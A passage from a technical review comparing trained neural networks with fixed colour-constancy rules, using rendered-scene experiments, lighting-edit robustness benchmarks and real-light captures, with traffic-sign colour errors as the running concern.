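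A rule can fail often even when its failures are predictable. On ColorChecker, a standard set of photographs with known light colours, the same researchers report an average error of 7.55° for the white-patch rule, against 1.58° to 2.95° for the six networks. Under white light, an estimate has to be at least 7.7° off before von Kries correction can turn the orange sign red, and at least 15° off before it can turn the red sign orange. In the worst quarter of photographs, the white-patch error averages 16.1°, enough for either mistake, while the networks' averages are between 3.6° and 6.6°. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the lights in the photographs aren't white and many errors are in a harmless direction. A network doesn't have to estimate the light at all. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, trained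 networks to identify surface colours directly.

The inequality shows which lights cause a failure, but it is also of limited use on the road, where the camera system has no measurement of the light. If it had one, it could simply correct for the light. The calculation is most useful where someone controls the lighting. In a tunnel or a depot, an engineer can choose lamps with $e_R/e_G$ between 0.5 and 1.4 and confirm that both signs, when new, will get the right label.

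## Trained colour classifiers and fixed rules compared in rendered scenes

Comparing a fixed rule with a trained network on the same images requires knowing the true light and reflectance in each image. Photographs seldom come with that information, and calibrated collections rarely hold more than a thousand images. In 2020, Flachot and colleagues avoided this problem by rendering their images with a program that simulates light at each wavelength. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) revised some of the tests and figures.

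### The room and the two networks

Every image shows the same simple room, with one lamp on the ceiling and six coloured patches on the back wall. A single object floats in the room at a random position and angle. It has one of 2,115 shapes and the measured surface reflectance of one of the 1,600 Munsell papers. The lamp has the spectrum of one of 279 natural lights, 43 of them standard daylights and 236 measured in forests. The program computed each image at 20 wavelengths and reduced it to three channels using the sensitivities of the cones in the human eye.

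The network had to identify the object's Munsell paper from 1,600 options, so guessing would be right 0.0625% of the time. The network was small, with three layers of local filters followed by two layers that combine information from the whole picture. The researchers trained ten copies, called DeepCC, on images under the varied lights and another ten, called Deep65, on images under a single standard daylight, D65. Each training set had 446,400 images, a tenth of which the researchers held back for checking.

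On the held-back images, DeepCC identified the exact paper 76% of the time, compared with 86% for Deep65. Deep65 had the easier task because the lighting in its images never changed.

### ΔE and the colour constancy index

Flachot and colleagues measured errors in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. Its coordinates are lightness $L^*$, a green-to-red scale $a^*$ and a blue-to-yellow scale $b^*$. The distance between two colours is

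$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

People can barely distinguish two colours about 2.3 ΔE apart, and neighbouring Munsell papers are typically 7.3 ΔE apart. A network's error is the distance between the correct paper and the predicted paper, so it is zero when the prediction is correct.

An error of 5 ΔE is impressive if the light has shifted the object's colour by 20, and poor if it has shifted it by 5. The colour constancy index takes this into account. Suppose the object is made of paper $M$, the light is $I$, and the network answers $N$. Then

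$$\text{CCI} = 1 - \frac{\lvert C_I^N - C_I^M \rvert}{\lvert C_{D65}^M - C_I^M \rvert}$$

where $C_I^M$ is the colour of paper $M$ under light $I$. The numerator is the network's error, and the denominator is how far the light has moved the object's colour away from its daylight appearance. If the light moves the colour by 10 and the error is 4, the index is 0.6. A correct answer scores 1, and ignoring the light altogether scores about 0. An error of 15 would give −0.5, which means that the network did worse than it would have done by taking the object's colour at face value.

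### Results under four new lights

The main test used 330 of the papers under four lights that neither network had been trained on (yellow, blue, green and red, each 10 ΔE from neutral). The researchers rendered ten images of each paper under each light. DeepCC's median accuracy across these combinations was 80%, and Deep65's was 0%. With exact answers counted as zero error, DeepCC's answer was within 5 ΔE of the correct paper in 85% of the images, within 10 ΔE in 93% and within 19 ΔE in 99%.

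Deep65's result of zero, which would be alarming in a sign classifier, is largely due to the fine colour distinctions this task requires. These lights shift an object's colour by a median of 9.4 ΔE, more than the gap between neighbouring papers, so a system that ignores the light will generally name the wrong paper. Sign colours are much further apart. The red and orange signs used above to try out the fixed rules differ by about 35 ΔE if their channel values are linear sRGB, so a shift of 10 ΔE would not usually cause one to be mistaken for the other. Training under a single light clearly harmed colour constancy here, but the experiment did not measure how many sign labels it would change.

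The researchers also ran fixed rules on the same images. For each rule, they divided every pixel by the rule's estimate of the light's colour (von Kries correction), cut out the object using its known outline, and averaged its colour. They then compared the result with the same object rendered under D65. To set an upper limit for such methods, they repeated this with the true colour of the light.

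| Method | Median ΔE | Median constancy index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCC | 0 | 1 |
| Von Kries correction with the true light | 2.9 | 0.65 |
| Grey-world | 4.6 | 0.48 |
| No correction | 9.4 | 0 |

White-patch did worse than grey-world. The object floats close to the camera, so when its paper is light-coloured, the brightest pixels tend to be on the object, and the rule uses the object's colour as its estimate of the lamp's. The room's fairly neutral walls helped grey-world.

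Von Kries correction performs worse than the network, even though it uses the true light and the network is never given it. The correction is exact only when the sensors are narrow-band and the light is the same everywhere. Neither condition holds in this room, because the cones respond to broad bands of wavelengths and the walls reflect some of their own colour onto the object. Dividing the whole picture by the same three numbers can't undo these effects, whereas a network can learn different corrections for different positions in the room.

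The comparison in the table nevertheless favours the network. DeepCC picks from a list, so a nearly correct answer becomes exactly correct, while the fixed rules have to produce a colour on a continuous scale. The median error of 2.9 is less than half the usual gap between papers, so rounding each corrected colour to the nearest paper would probably have reduced many of those errors to zero. DeepCC had also trained on some 400,000 images of the same room. However, the rules were given a perfect outline of the object, whereas the network had to find the outline itself.

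Flachot and colleagues also do not report a label flip rate. With 80% accuracy under each of two lights, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

### What the network takes from the room

DeepCC could have been using the six patches, the walls, or light bouncing between the walls and the object. To find out which, the researchers changed the room and tested the same networks without retraining. The last two rows below come from the 2020 version of the study, and the others come from the journal version.

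| Change to the image | Median accuracy | Median ΔE | Median constancy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Patches removed | 40% | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| Patches shown as they look under D65 | 25% | 5.6 | 0.23 |
| Object pasted into a room lit by D65 | 0% | 11.4 | −0.46 |
| Object pasted into a room under a random natural light | 0% | 17.0 | −1.32 |
| Object on a black background | 0% | 36.7 | −3.9 |

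The fourth row is the most informative because the object is lit differently from its surroundings, for example by the red lamp in a room that appears to be in ordinary daylight. On these images, DeepCC's median error of 11.4 is almost the same as Deep65's 11.3 and not far above the 9.4 for no correction. So DeepCC apparently used the surroundings to estimate the light, which made it neutral, and treated the whole colour shift as part of the surface's colour. When Flachot and colleagues used random lights for the room, the error grew with the difference between the light on the object and the light on the room (a correlation of 0.59).

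It's hard to call this a defect of the network, because the pasted object has nearly the same pixels as an object of another colour under D65, and the researchers expect that people would fail too. But this situation also occurs on streets. Headlights may fall on a sign while sodium lamps light everything around it, or a sign may stand in blue shade while the camera mostly sees sunlit road. DeepCC was accurate when one lamp lit everything because it used context, but using context gives the wrong colour when the object is lit differently from its surroundings. Grey-world has this weakness for the same reason.

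DeepCC's error on the black background is harder to interpret. Ignoring the light would produce an error of about 9.4 ΔE, and DeepCC's was nearly four times that, too large for a lack of constancy to explain. Its training images always showed objects in a room, so much of the failure probably comes from the unfamiliar kind of image. However, a night frame that is black except for a lit sign is fairly similar, and the fixed rules turn that sign grey.

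The ten copies of DeepCC differed even though they had the same design and training images. Removing the patches reduced accuracy by about 20% in one copy and 60% in another, and hiding only the red patch reduced it by 22% in one copy and 2.3% in another. An engineer who tests one copy therefore learns less about the next than they would with a fixed rule, whose copies are identical.

Flachot and colleagues also trained four other networks, including the standard designs MobileNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-50. These three had median accuracies of 95% to 100% in the normal room and hardly depended on the patches. But all four networks still depended on the room, and their accuracy fell to 0% in the wrongly lit room, with median errors between 10.0 and 11.2 ΔE.

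Examining the networks' layers did not give a simple explanation of how they correct for light. In DeepCC, constancy rose steadily from the first layer to the last, so an engineer has no single stage to inspect, unlike the three divisors in von Kries correction. DeepCC's internal arrangement of colours closely resembled the Munsell system (91% of the variation in one layer). The other architectures had better constancy even though their best match was 53%, so a human-like map of colour is evidently not necessary for this task.

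### Better results under daylight colours

The yellow and blue test lights lie along the range of daylight colours between dusk and open shade, while the green and red ones fall outside that range. DeepCC did best under the yellow light and worst under the red one. Its mean index values were 0.96 for yellow and 0.82 for red in the 2020 version, and 0.86 and 0.64 in the journal version.

The likely cause is the training lights. All were natural, so they varied mostly between yellow and blue, and the red test light was 7.9 ΔE from the nearest of them. People have a related bias, in that they notice changes of light less easily along the daylight range than across it. This is worrying for a road camera, because the artificial lamps that light a scene at night may not resemble any daylight.

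Varied lighting seems to matter more than colour labels for learning colour constancy. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, Ernst, López and colleagues (2024) trained a network without colour labels to give similar internal codes to successive views of the same object as the lighting changed. The codes became largely independent of the lighting.

### From the rendered room to a street

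The four test lights are mild, each 10 ΔE from neutral. The warm light of strength (1.3, 0.9, 0.5) that turned the orange sign red is about 33 ΔE from white, again treating the channels as those of a screen. None of the test lights resembles sodium lighting. An accuracy of 80% under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a street at night.

All the surfaces are perfectly matt, so the images contain no gloss, rain or retroreflective sheeting. The networks received the rendered values directly, without a camera's clipping, noise, automatic white balance, gamma or compression. This makes the task easier for the fixed rules too, since white-patch, for example, never has to handle a saturated highlight. There is only one room, so the networks could have memorised its walls. The results show that a network can learn colour constancy from varied light and that it then relies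 on the surroundings, but the figures apply only to this room.

### Two more realistic scenes, with people for comparison

Members of the same laboratory in Giessen, Germany, have since tested a larger network in richer scenes. In *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) used a virtual office and a virtual landscape with cliffs, trees and a lake. Ten people viewed the office through a headset, and ten others viewed the landscape. Each memorised a grey toy lizard under neutral light. The light then changed, and after a minute they had to pick out the same lizard from five.

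One of the five had the true grey surface, which counts as 100% constancy. Another had a surface that, under the new light, sent back the light the grey one had sent back under the neutral lamp. Choosing that one counts as 0%. Two were in between, and the fifth overshot. The network, built around a 50-layer ResNet, had to estimate the surface colour at every pixel, from which the researchers worked out which lizard it would have matched. (This index isn't computed in the same way as DeepCC's, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.)

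The researchers then disabled one clue at a time. They put the lizard on a leaf whose pixels stayed the same under every light, or added a bright object that always looked white. They also shifted the scene's average colour against the light by adding coloured objects or repainting what was there. The table gives the change in the index, in percentage points, for the office and then the landscape.

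| Disabled clue | People | Network | Grey-world | White-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface under the object | −24, −14 | −17, −16 | −10, 0 | 0, +4 |
| Brightest area | −8, −1 | 0, −11 | −1, −1 | −19, −23 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −23, −14 | −37, −64 | −88, −15 | −40, −33 |
| Scene average, by repainting | −76, −73 | −87, −78 | −85, −15 | −15, −6 |

Repainting the scene ruined colour constancy for both people and the network, so both are vulnerable to changes in context. Adding objects affected the network more than people. In the landscape, some floating coloured spheres lowered people's scores by 14 points and the network's by 64. The researchers warn that the network's scores are unstable in this condition because its estimates for the five lizards lie close together. If the effect is real, it matters on a road, where large coloured vehicles keep entering the frame.

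Grey-world's apparent robustness in the landscape is an accident of averaging. Grass and trees give the scene a greenish average, and the rule scored between 117% and 123% under green and yellow lights but less than 15% under blue and red ones. White-patch's losses are probably understated too, because the added white object was missing from many of the images.

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues conclude that their network behaves more like people than the fixed rules do. Its agreement score is 1.1, against 0.82 for the best fixed rules. Each score is the raw agreement divided by 0.632, the agreement between one person and the rest. The raw agreement is about 0.70 for the network and 0.52 for the rules, so the network is clearly closer to people but is not a near-perfect match.

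In a second experiment, with 16 people and four leaf colours, the network matched people less closely. People lost constancy mainly when the light's colour was opposite to the leaf's. In the office, the network's loss was about the same for opposite and similar colours (3.9 and 3.1 points), and in the landscape it was large for both (27.6 and 24.6).

Here too, severe failures don't show in the averages. A table in the preprint by Heidari-Gorji and colleagues gives the index for each light separately. Under green light in the landscape, with the object on a rose-coloured leaf, the index was 36% with all the clues present and 2% with the leaf's clue disabled.

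The extension only partly addresses the objection that one bare room is too simple. The researchers adjusted the network on ordinary images of the same two scenes before testing it, the object to identify was always grey, and the images were again rendered.

### Colour categories in a network trained on objects

The networks discussed so far learned to report surface colour, whereas most recognition networks learn to name objects and learn about colour incidentally. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a network divides hues into categories, as people do.

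The researchers froze ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and replaced its last layer with a new one, which they trained to sort coloured words by hue. The training words came from a few narrow bands of hue, for instance six. The researchers then tested the network on words in every hue and noted where its output changed from one band to the next.

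They next moved all the bands slightly and trained a new layer. If the network represented hue smoothly, each border between two bands should move with them, but if it had categories, the borders should stay in place. The team repeated this for 150 positions and for four to nine bands. Across the resulting 900 layers, the borders gathered in about seven places.

The borders were not completely fixed. The pattern overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with a simulation in which the borders followed the bands. A second method began with 100 random sets of seven borders and repeatedly kept and recombined the sets that the network learned fastest. Twelve runs of this search put the borders in nearly the same places, except for the one between green and turquoise.

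The first version of the paper had no human data. After the reviewers objected, de Vries and colleagues added a test in which ten people (two of them authors) matched a coloured ring to one of seven discs. The borders between their colour categories were similar to the network's, with narrow categories between red and yellow and the widest in green.

The reviewers also asked what causes the categories. When the team shifted the hues of the training photographs at random, clear borders no longer appeared. A network trained to tell natural scenes from man-made ones divided the hues quite differently. Object recognition therefore explains the categories only in part, since even an untrained network showed a faint tendency towards fixed borders, and the colours common in the photographs account for some of the borders' positions.

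These results do not show colour constancy, because the words and drawings had flat screen colours and the team never changed the colour of the light. They did vary the brightness of the background, which moved the borders between hues only slightly. A network with stable borders can still misclassify an orange sign when a reddish lamp changes the sign's pixels.

The positions of the borders suggest where lighting would do the most harm. The reddish lamp that made the hue threshold fail shifts the orange sign's hue by about 12°. A shift that large is more likely to cross a border where categories are narrow, as they are around red, orange and yellow. Some of the deeper or retrained ResNets tested had no border between red and orange, the colours of prohibition and roadworks signs.

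A network can also contain colour information that has little influence on which images it treats as similar. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) grouped images of coloured stripes according to the networks' internal codes. On a measure of how well the groups followed colour, a network trained to classify images scored 0.22 and one trained to divide images into regions scored 0.15. A fixed algorithm based on wavelets, which break an image into patterns of different sizes, scored 0.81. These results need not conflict with those of de Vries and colleagues, who trained a new layer specifically to extract colour, whereas the stripe test used the codes unchanged.

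In another experiment, on reflectance, de Vries and colleagues took 14 kinds of hand-drawn object, such as ducks, apples and school buses, and filled each kind with its own narrow range of colours. They trained a new last layer on these drawings, then recoloured the objects with every hue. Recognition stayed high while the new colour was in the same colour category as the original, but in most cases it dropped steeply once the colour fell in a different one, although the shape had not changed. The layer had learned to rely on colour because colour was a reliable clue to the object in the training drawings, and it continued to do so after recolouring made that clue unreliable.

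## Object classifiers tested on photographs with altered lighting

Rendered scenes have known lights and reflectances but contain few kinds of object. Photographs show real objects such as dogs, buses and stop signs, but usually nobody has measured the light. Testers therefore change the brightness, contrast or colour of labelled photographs, run the same classifier on the original and edited versions, and compare the outputs. The label should stay the same because the edit doesn't change which object is in the picture.

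### What the edits imitate and leave out

ImageNet-C, the best-known set of edits, comes from the same 2019 benchmark as ImageNet-P. It applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test photographs, which cover 1,000 categories of object. Two of the 15, brightness and contrast, mainly concern lighting.

The brightness edit raises a pixel's largest channel by a fixed amount and scales the other two by the same factor, which preserves the hue. Adding 0.5 to the orange sign at (0.60, 0.20, 0.05) raises red to its maximum and gives (1.00, 0.33, 0.08), so the ratio of red to green stays at 3. Real overexposure, which clips each channel separately, cut that ratio to 1.25. The edit therefore does not reproduce the color shift that makes an overexposed orange sign look yellow. It also only lightens images, so it simulates dusk poorly.

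The contrast edit moves every pixel towards the picture's average. At a factor of 0.3, two pixels that were 100 levels apart end up 30 apart. The edit can be reversed except for rounding, so the information is still in the picture. A wrong label after this edit is therefore a failure of invariance and can't be attributed to lost visibility.

| Edit | What it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
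| Brightness | A longer exposure or a stronger lamp | Separate clipping of the channels, sensor noise, new shadows |
| Contrast | Haze, flat light or stray light in the lens | Glare concentrated around a lamp |
| Colour cast | Coloured light or a white-balance error | Differently coloured lights in one scene, metamers, colour reflected between surfaces |
| Relighting | A lamp in a new place | Sensor noise and clipping; software also has to guess the reflectance |

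Only relighting can add a shadow or a highlight, because the other edits take no account of the objects' shapes. In *PI-Light* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the software first estimates each surface's colour, orientation, roughness and metallic quality. It then generates the picture under the new light, guided by the rule that the picture should equal surface colour times diffuse light, plus highlights. The researchers show an earlier relighting model changing the colour of a carpet along with the light. A tester who used such a model would change both reflectance and illumination, and for a colour classifier the correct label might change too.

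### White-balance errors in 2019

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, tested networks on photographs with colour casts from wrong white balance. People tend to throw away photographs with a strong cast, so the web collections used to train networks contain few of them.

Imitating these errors is harder than it looks. The camera's nonlinear steps come after white balance, so three multipliers on the stored picture can't reproduce the result, and ImageNet has no RAW files to start again from. Afifi and Brown instead learned the change from examples. They had 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other versions made from the same RAW file, at five colour temperatures from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin and in two camera styles. (The temperature describes the light the camera assumes. A camera set for an orange 2,850 K lamp turns a daylight scene blue.) For each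 pair they fitted a 3 × 9 matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\lVert M\,\varphi(I_{\text{correct}}) - I_{t} \rVert_F, \qquad \varphi = [R,\,G,\,B,\,RG,\,RB,\,GB,\,R^2,\,G^2,\,B^2]^T$$

where $I_t$ is the version at temperature $t$ and the double bars stand for the overall size of the error. The squares and products let the matrix bend colours as the camera does. Given a new photograph, the program finds the 25 examples with the most similar mix of colours, averages their matrices, with closer matches counting for more, and applies the result.

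Afifi and Brown made ten versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs except 899 greyscale ones, producing 491,010 images in all. Six networks trained on ordinary ImageNet lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. Depth made little difference, as AlexNet, the oldest and shallowest, lost 11.2 points and the 101-layer ResNet lost 10.9. These figures are averages over all ten versions, and for most photographs one of the five colour temperatures is close to the correct one, so the strongest casts probably reduce accuracy considerably more. Two networks that label every pixel of a scene lost only 2.4 and 2.6 points of pixel accuracy on the ADE20K collection.

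The usual remedy at the time was colour jitter, which randomly shifts the channels or hue of training pictures. Afifi and Brown objected that jitter produces colours that cameras rarely do, such as purple grass and green skin. They retrained networks with their own emulated errors and compared the results with those from two kinds of jitter and from software that corrects the white balance of the training pictures. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy in percent. The first two columns use CIFAR-10, and the last two use photographs of the same ten categories, which Afifi and Brown developed from RAW files.

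| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, emulated errors | From RAW, automatic white balance | From RAW, varied white balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| Corrected by software | 93.2 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 75.7 |
| With hue jitter | 92.3 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| With channel jitter | 92.2 | 87.2 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| With emulated errors | 92.6 | 88.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 |

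The second column is somewhat circular, as Afifi and Brown acknowledge, because the same program made the training and test errors. The 15,098 RAW pictures avoid this problem because they were made from 518 files with Adobe's converter, which closely matches what a camera does. The five kinds of training rank in the same order on these pictures, so the emulation was evidently realistic enough to pick the best one. But the advantage of realistic errors over channel jitter shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.9. Jitter recovered 4.5 points under varied white balance and the realistic errors recovered 5.4, so most of the benefit came from varying the colours at all, even unrealistically.

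Jitter did worse at labelling pixels. On ADE20K pictures with emulated errors, SegNet's pixel accuracy was 55.7% after ordinary training, 58.1% after training on those errors, and between 53% and 54% after training with either kind of jitter. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the errors cut AlexNet's accuracy from 76.8% to 52.6%. Training on emulated errors raised it to 67.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 3.3 points.

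Correcting the test pictures, without any retraining, also raised AlexNet's accuracy on the RAW set from 73.4% to 77.2%. Accuracy reached 78.4% when the training pictures had been corrected in the same way. Afifi and Brown report no results for these remedies on full ImageNet because they judged that retraining would take too much computation.

### Newer models under brightness and contrast edits

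Many current classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network that turns each picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a small classifier can use. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of these models, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. The researchers applied each edit at five evenly spaced strengths and averaged the accuracy, given here in percent.

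| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food-101 | DINOv2, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Glass-like blur | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 |

Lighting edits lower scores by at most 3.6 points, much less than blur does. Scores fall more for food than for general objects, perhaps because colour is more useful for recognising a dish than a bus. DINOv2's scores fall less than CLIP's, but this isn't clear evidence that it is a better foundation model, because its classifier had trained on labelled pictures from each collection, while CLIP only matched pictures to category names.

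Liu and colleagues did not test colour casts, and their contrast edit stopped at a factor of 0.3, so comparing these losses with the 10 to 11 points lost in 2019 does not show that newer models have solved the problem.

Changes in contrast can harm a weak network far more than a strong one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that AlexNet has 40.6% accuracy on brightened pictures, while a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO has 58.9%. On pictures with altered contrast, AlexNet's accuracy falls to 8.4% and the ResNet's to 52.4%.

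Large training sets don't guarantee stability under altered lighting. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a people-recognition test in which brightness and contrast edits barely affected CLIP but badly degraded the performance of ALIGN, another model trained on pictures with text, once the edits were more than moderate. The choice between two such models could matter a lot for a system that has to find road workers.

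Overall robustness scores can hide how well a model handles changes in lighting. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's successor to DINOv2, reports the best ImageNet-C robustness of the models it compares, but that score combines lighting with noise, blur and weather. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of contrast and found that the ranking of models can change between levels, so even choosing a model by its average score across contrast levels may give the wrong one for a particular road.

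Park, Pal and Mok (2026) also address food in *Enhanced Food Category Recognition under Illumination-Induced Domain Shift*. They planned to vary the colour temperature and intensity of the light in two image collections, Food-101 and Fruits-360, and to train networks on similarly edited images. In the abstract, they claim large losses and large improvements. However, in the experiments section they give only what they "expect" to happen and report no measured accuracies, so the paper is a test plan and provides no evidence.

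### Average accuracy, label flips and stable features

None of these accuracy figures is a label flip rate. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ on the original pictures and $b$ on the edited ones, and $a + b$ is at least 1, its flip rate $F$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$\lvert a - b \rvert \;\le\; F \;\le\; 2 - a - b$$

The upper limit holds because the classifier must label at least $a + b - 1$ of the pictures correctly both times, and those labels can't have flipped. For DINOv2 on ImageNet under the contrast edit, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 27%. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with white-balance errors, it could be anywhere from 13.6% to 27%. The two models could therefore have the same flip rate, even though one lost 0.2 points of accuracy and the other lost 13.6. Kalita and Singh counted flips under mild brightening, but in other networks.

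Liu and colleagues measured something else again, the movement of the embedding. Every embedding in their tests has length 1. One of their measures takes the two versions of a picture whose embeddings point in the most different directions and computes $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$ from the angle $\theta$ between them. Another takes half the largest distance between two embeddings, which turns out to be just the square root of the first. Their preferred measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that holds the embeddings of all the versions:

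$$r = \min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\lVert f(x_k) - c \rVert_2$$

Here $x_k$ is the picture after edit $k$ (the unedited picture counts as one version), $f$ is the model and $c$ is the centre of the ball. A radius of 0 means the edits do not change the model's output.

A small radius can rule out a change of label. CLIP scores a label by taking the dot product of the picture's embedding and the label's text embedding. Any two picture embeddings in the ball are at most $2r$ apart, so the gap between two labels' scores can change by at most $2r$ times the distance between their text embeddings. If $r$ is 0.08 and the embeddings of "stop sign" and "no entry" are 0.5 apart, the gap can change by at most 0.08. A 0.10 lead for "stop sign" over "no entry" would therefore survive, but a 0.02 lead might not. A large radius doesn't by itself show that the label will change, since the embedding may have moved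 in a direction that doesn't affect the choice.

The radius is still informative on average. Its correlation with the loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94 across the nine edits the researchers tried. Under brightness and contrast edits, DINOv2's embeddings moved less than those of a CLIP model with the same architecture and size. Larger models were more stable in the DINOv2 family but generally less stable in the CLIP family, so choosing a larger model does not always improve stability.

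Embeddings can also be stable but useless for classification. The researchers retrained CLIP, which had a radius of 0.084, to keep its embeddings steady under JPEG compression. When they rewarded only steadiness, the radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories fell to 0.16%, barely above guessing, presumably because the model had learned to give nearly every picture the same embedding. When they also rewarded staying close to the original embeddings, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

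### Do edits predict behaviour under real light?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models that label each pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same collection. They used the 15 edits at middle strength and real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Models that did well on the edits overall also tended to do well on the real photographs, with a correlation of 0.759. The correlation between results on the brightness edit and on real night photographs was only 0.270.

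That weak result is not surprising, since the edit lightens pictures and night darkens them. A darkening edit with added noise might have done better. Even the higher figure only concerns how models rank against each other, so a tester can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a model will lose after dark. Editing is better suited to white balance errors, because they happen in software and software can reproduce them.

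In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen and photographed the screen with the room lights on and off and with many camera settings. Adding strong digital edits to a ResNet-50's training images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on the real captures from 50.4% to 49.1%. However, the captures mostly test camera settings, because a screen emits its own light. With automatic exposure, the room lights changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points.

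A follow-up test in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) used printed photographs instead of a screen, under six lighting set-ups. Average accuracy over 12 model versions fell from 90.7% on the original files to 34.2% with automatic exposure. The largest DINOv2 fell from 94.7% to 62.8%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 from 86.0% to 17.6%. Real light appears to reduce accuracy far more than any edit does.

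Most of that drop may have little to do with light. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the same photographs and captured them under a lamp at five settings between 1% and 100% power. On the released captures of those 20 photographs, the 12 model versions averaged 28.4% with automatic exposure. On the new captures, they averaged 53.9% when a typical print was about 2 centimetres wide and 86.3% when it was 13 centimetres wide. Zooming in as well raised the average to 87.6%.

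Yuan and colleagues could not isolate the cause of the gap between the released captures and their own, because the printing, cameras and lamps all differed. They suggest, among other explanations, that the camera set its exposure for the large white page and left the small picture too dark. A sign beside a white lorry can be underexposed in the same way. Their lamp stayed one colour throughout, so the good results apply only to changes in the light's intensity.

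They also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under reflected, frontal and back lighting. Average accuracy was 62.5% with automatic exposure and 97.9% when they picked the best of 288 manual exposures for each model and scene. So the lighting seldom made the object unrecognisable. The 97.9% figure somewhat overstates the classifiers' accuracy, because with 288 attempts a few correct answers will be luck, and any of 118 breeds counted as "dog".

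Real night photographs remain hard for a small network trained on daytime ones. *IA-CLAHE* (Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 scored 81.2% on day photographs and 50.1% on night photographs from CODaN, a collection with ten kinds of object. The day and night photographs show different scenes, so some of the 31-point gap may come from content rather than lighting, and nobody can compute a flip rate from them. Larger systems that use relighting do well on dark photographs. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) reports 87.1% mean average precision, a standard detection score, on the low-light collection ExDark after relighting.

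Otsuka and colleagues adjusted the contrast of each picture before classification, which raised the night score on CODaN from 50.1% to 60.3% and lowered the day score by 0.8 points. Adjusting contrast can't add information about the scene, so the original photographs must already have contained enough to identify many of the objects the network had missed.

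## Vision-language models tested on colour and material constancy

An image classifier can only choose from its list of categories, so researchers can't ask it whether two surfaces are made of the same material. They can ask a vision-language model in ordinary words, so they can give it experiments that vision scientists designed for people and compare its answers with people's answers.

### How an experiment for people becomes a test for a model

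A common design is the two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant sees a reference object and two candidates and picks the one made of the same material as the reference. The participant doesn't need any vocabulary for surfaces. Guessing is right half the time, so a score well above 50% means that the participant used information in the images. A model gets the same images with a written question.

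Researchers know the correct answer for a rendered image, but the image may not contain enough information to determine it. For example, a polished surface and a slightly duller one can look identical under an overcast sky, because the sky has no sharp features for either surface to reflect. A model's score of 77% on such trials is good if people score 80% and poor if they score 99%. The human score is therefore a rough guide to how much information the images contain, but it isn't an upper limit on the model's score, because people make mistakes that a model may avoid.

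The wording of the question also matters, because "colour" can refer to the pixels or to the surface they depict. Two patches with identical pixels look different to people when one seems to lie in shadow, because people judge the surface. A model that calls the patches "the same colour" has therefore misjudged the surfaces, even though it is right about the pixels. *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (2024) describes a model trained to distinguish what a person would see from how the pixels differ.

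### People and 12 models on AppCon-Bench

The most detailed comparison, *APPCON-BENCH* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, November 2026), used rendered images of single objects on a wooden surface. It varied 15 base materials across three levels of roughness and three of metallic quality, giving 135 materials. The objects had ten shapes (a sphere, a blob, and eight spheres with ridges or bumps), and the light came from six panoramas, including a machine shop and a Chinese garden.

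The benchmark has 3,000 trials in five tasks. The researchers recruited 420 people online and collected seven answers to each trial. They also ran 12 open-weight VLMs seven times on each trial. The models come from the Qwen, Gemma, InternVL and LLaVA families and have 7 to 38 billion parameters.

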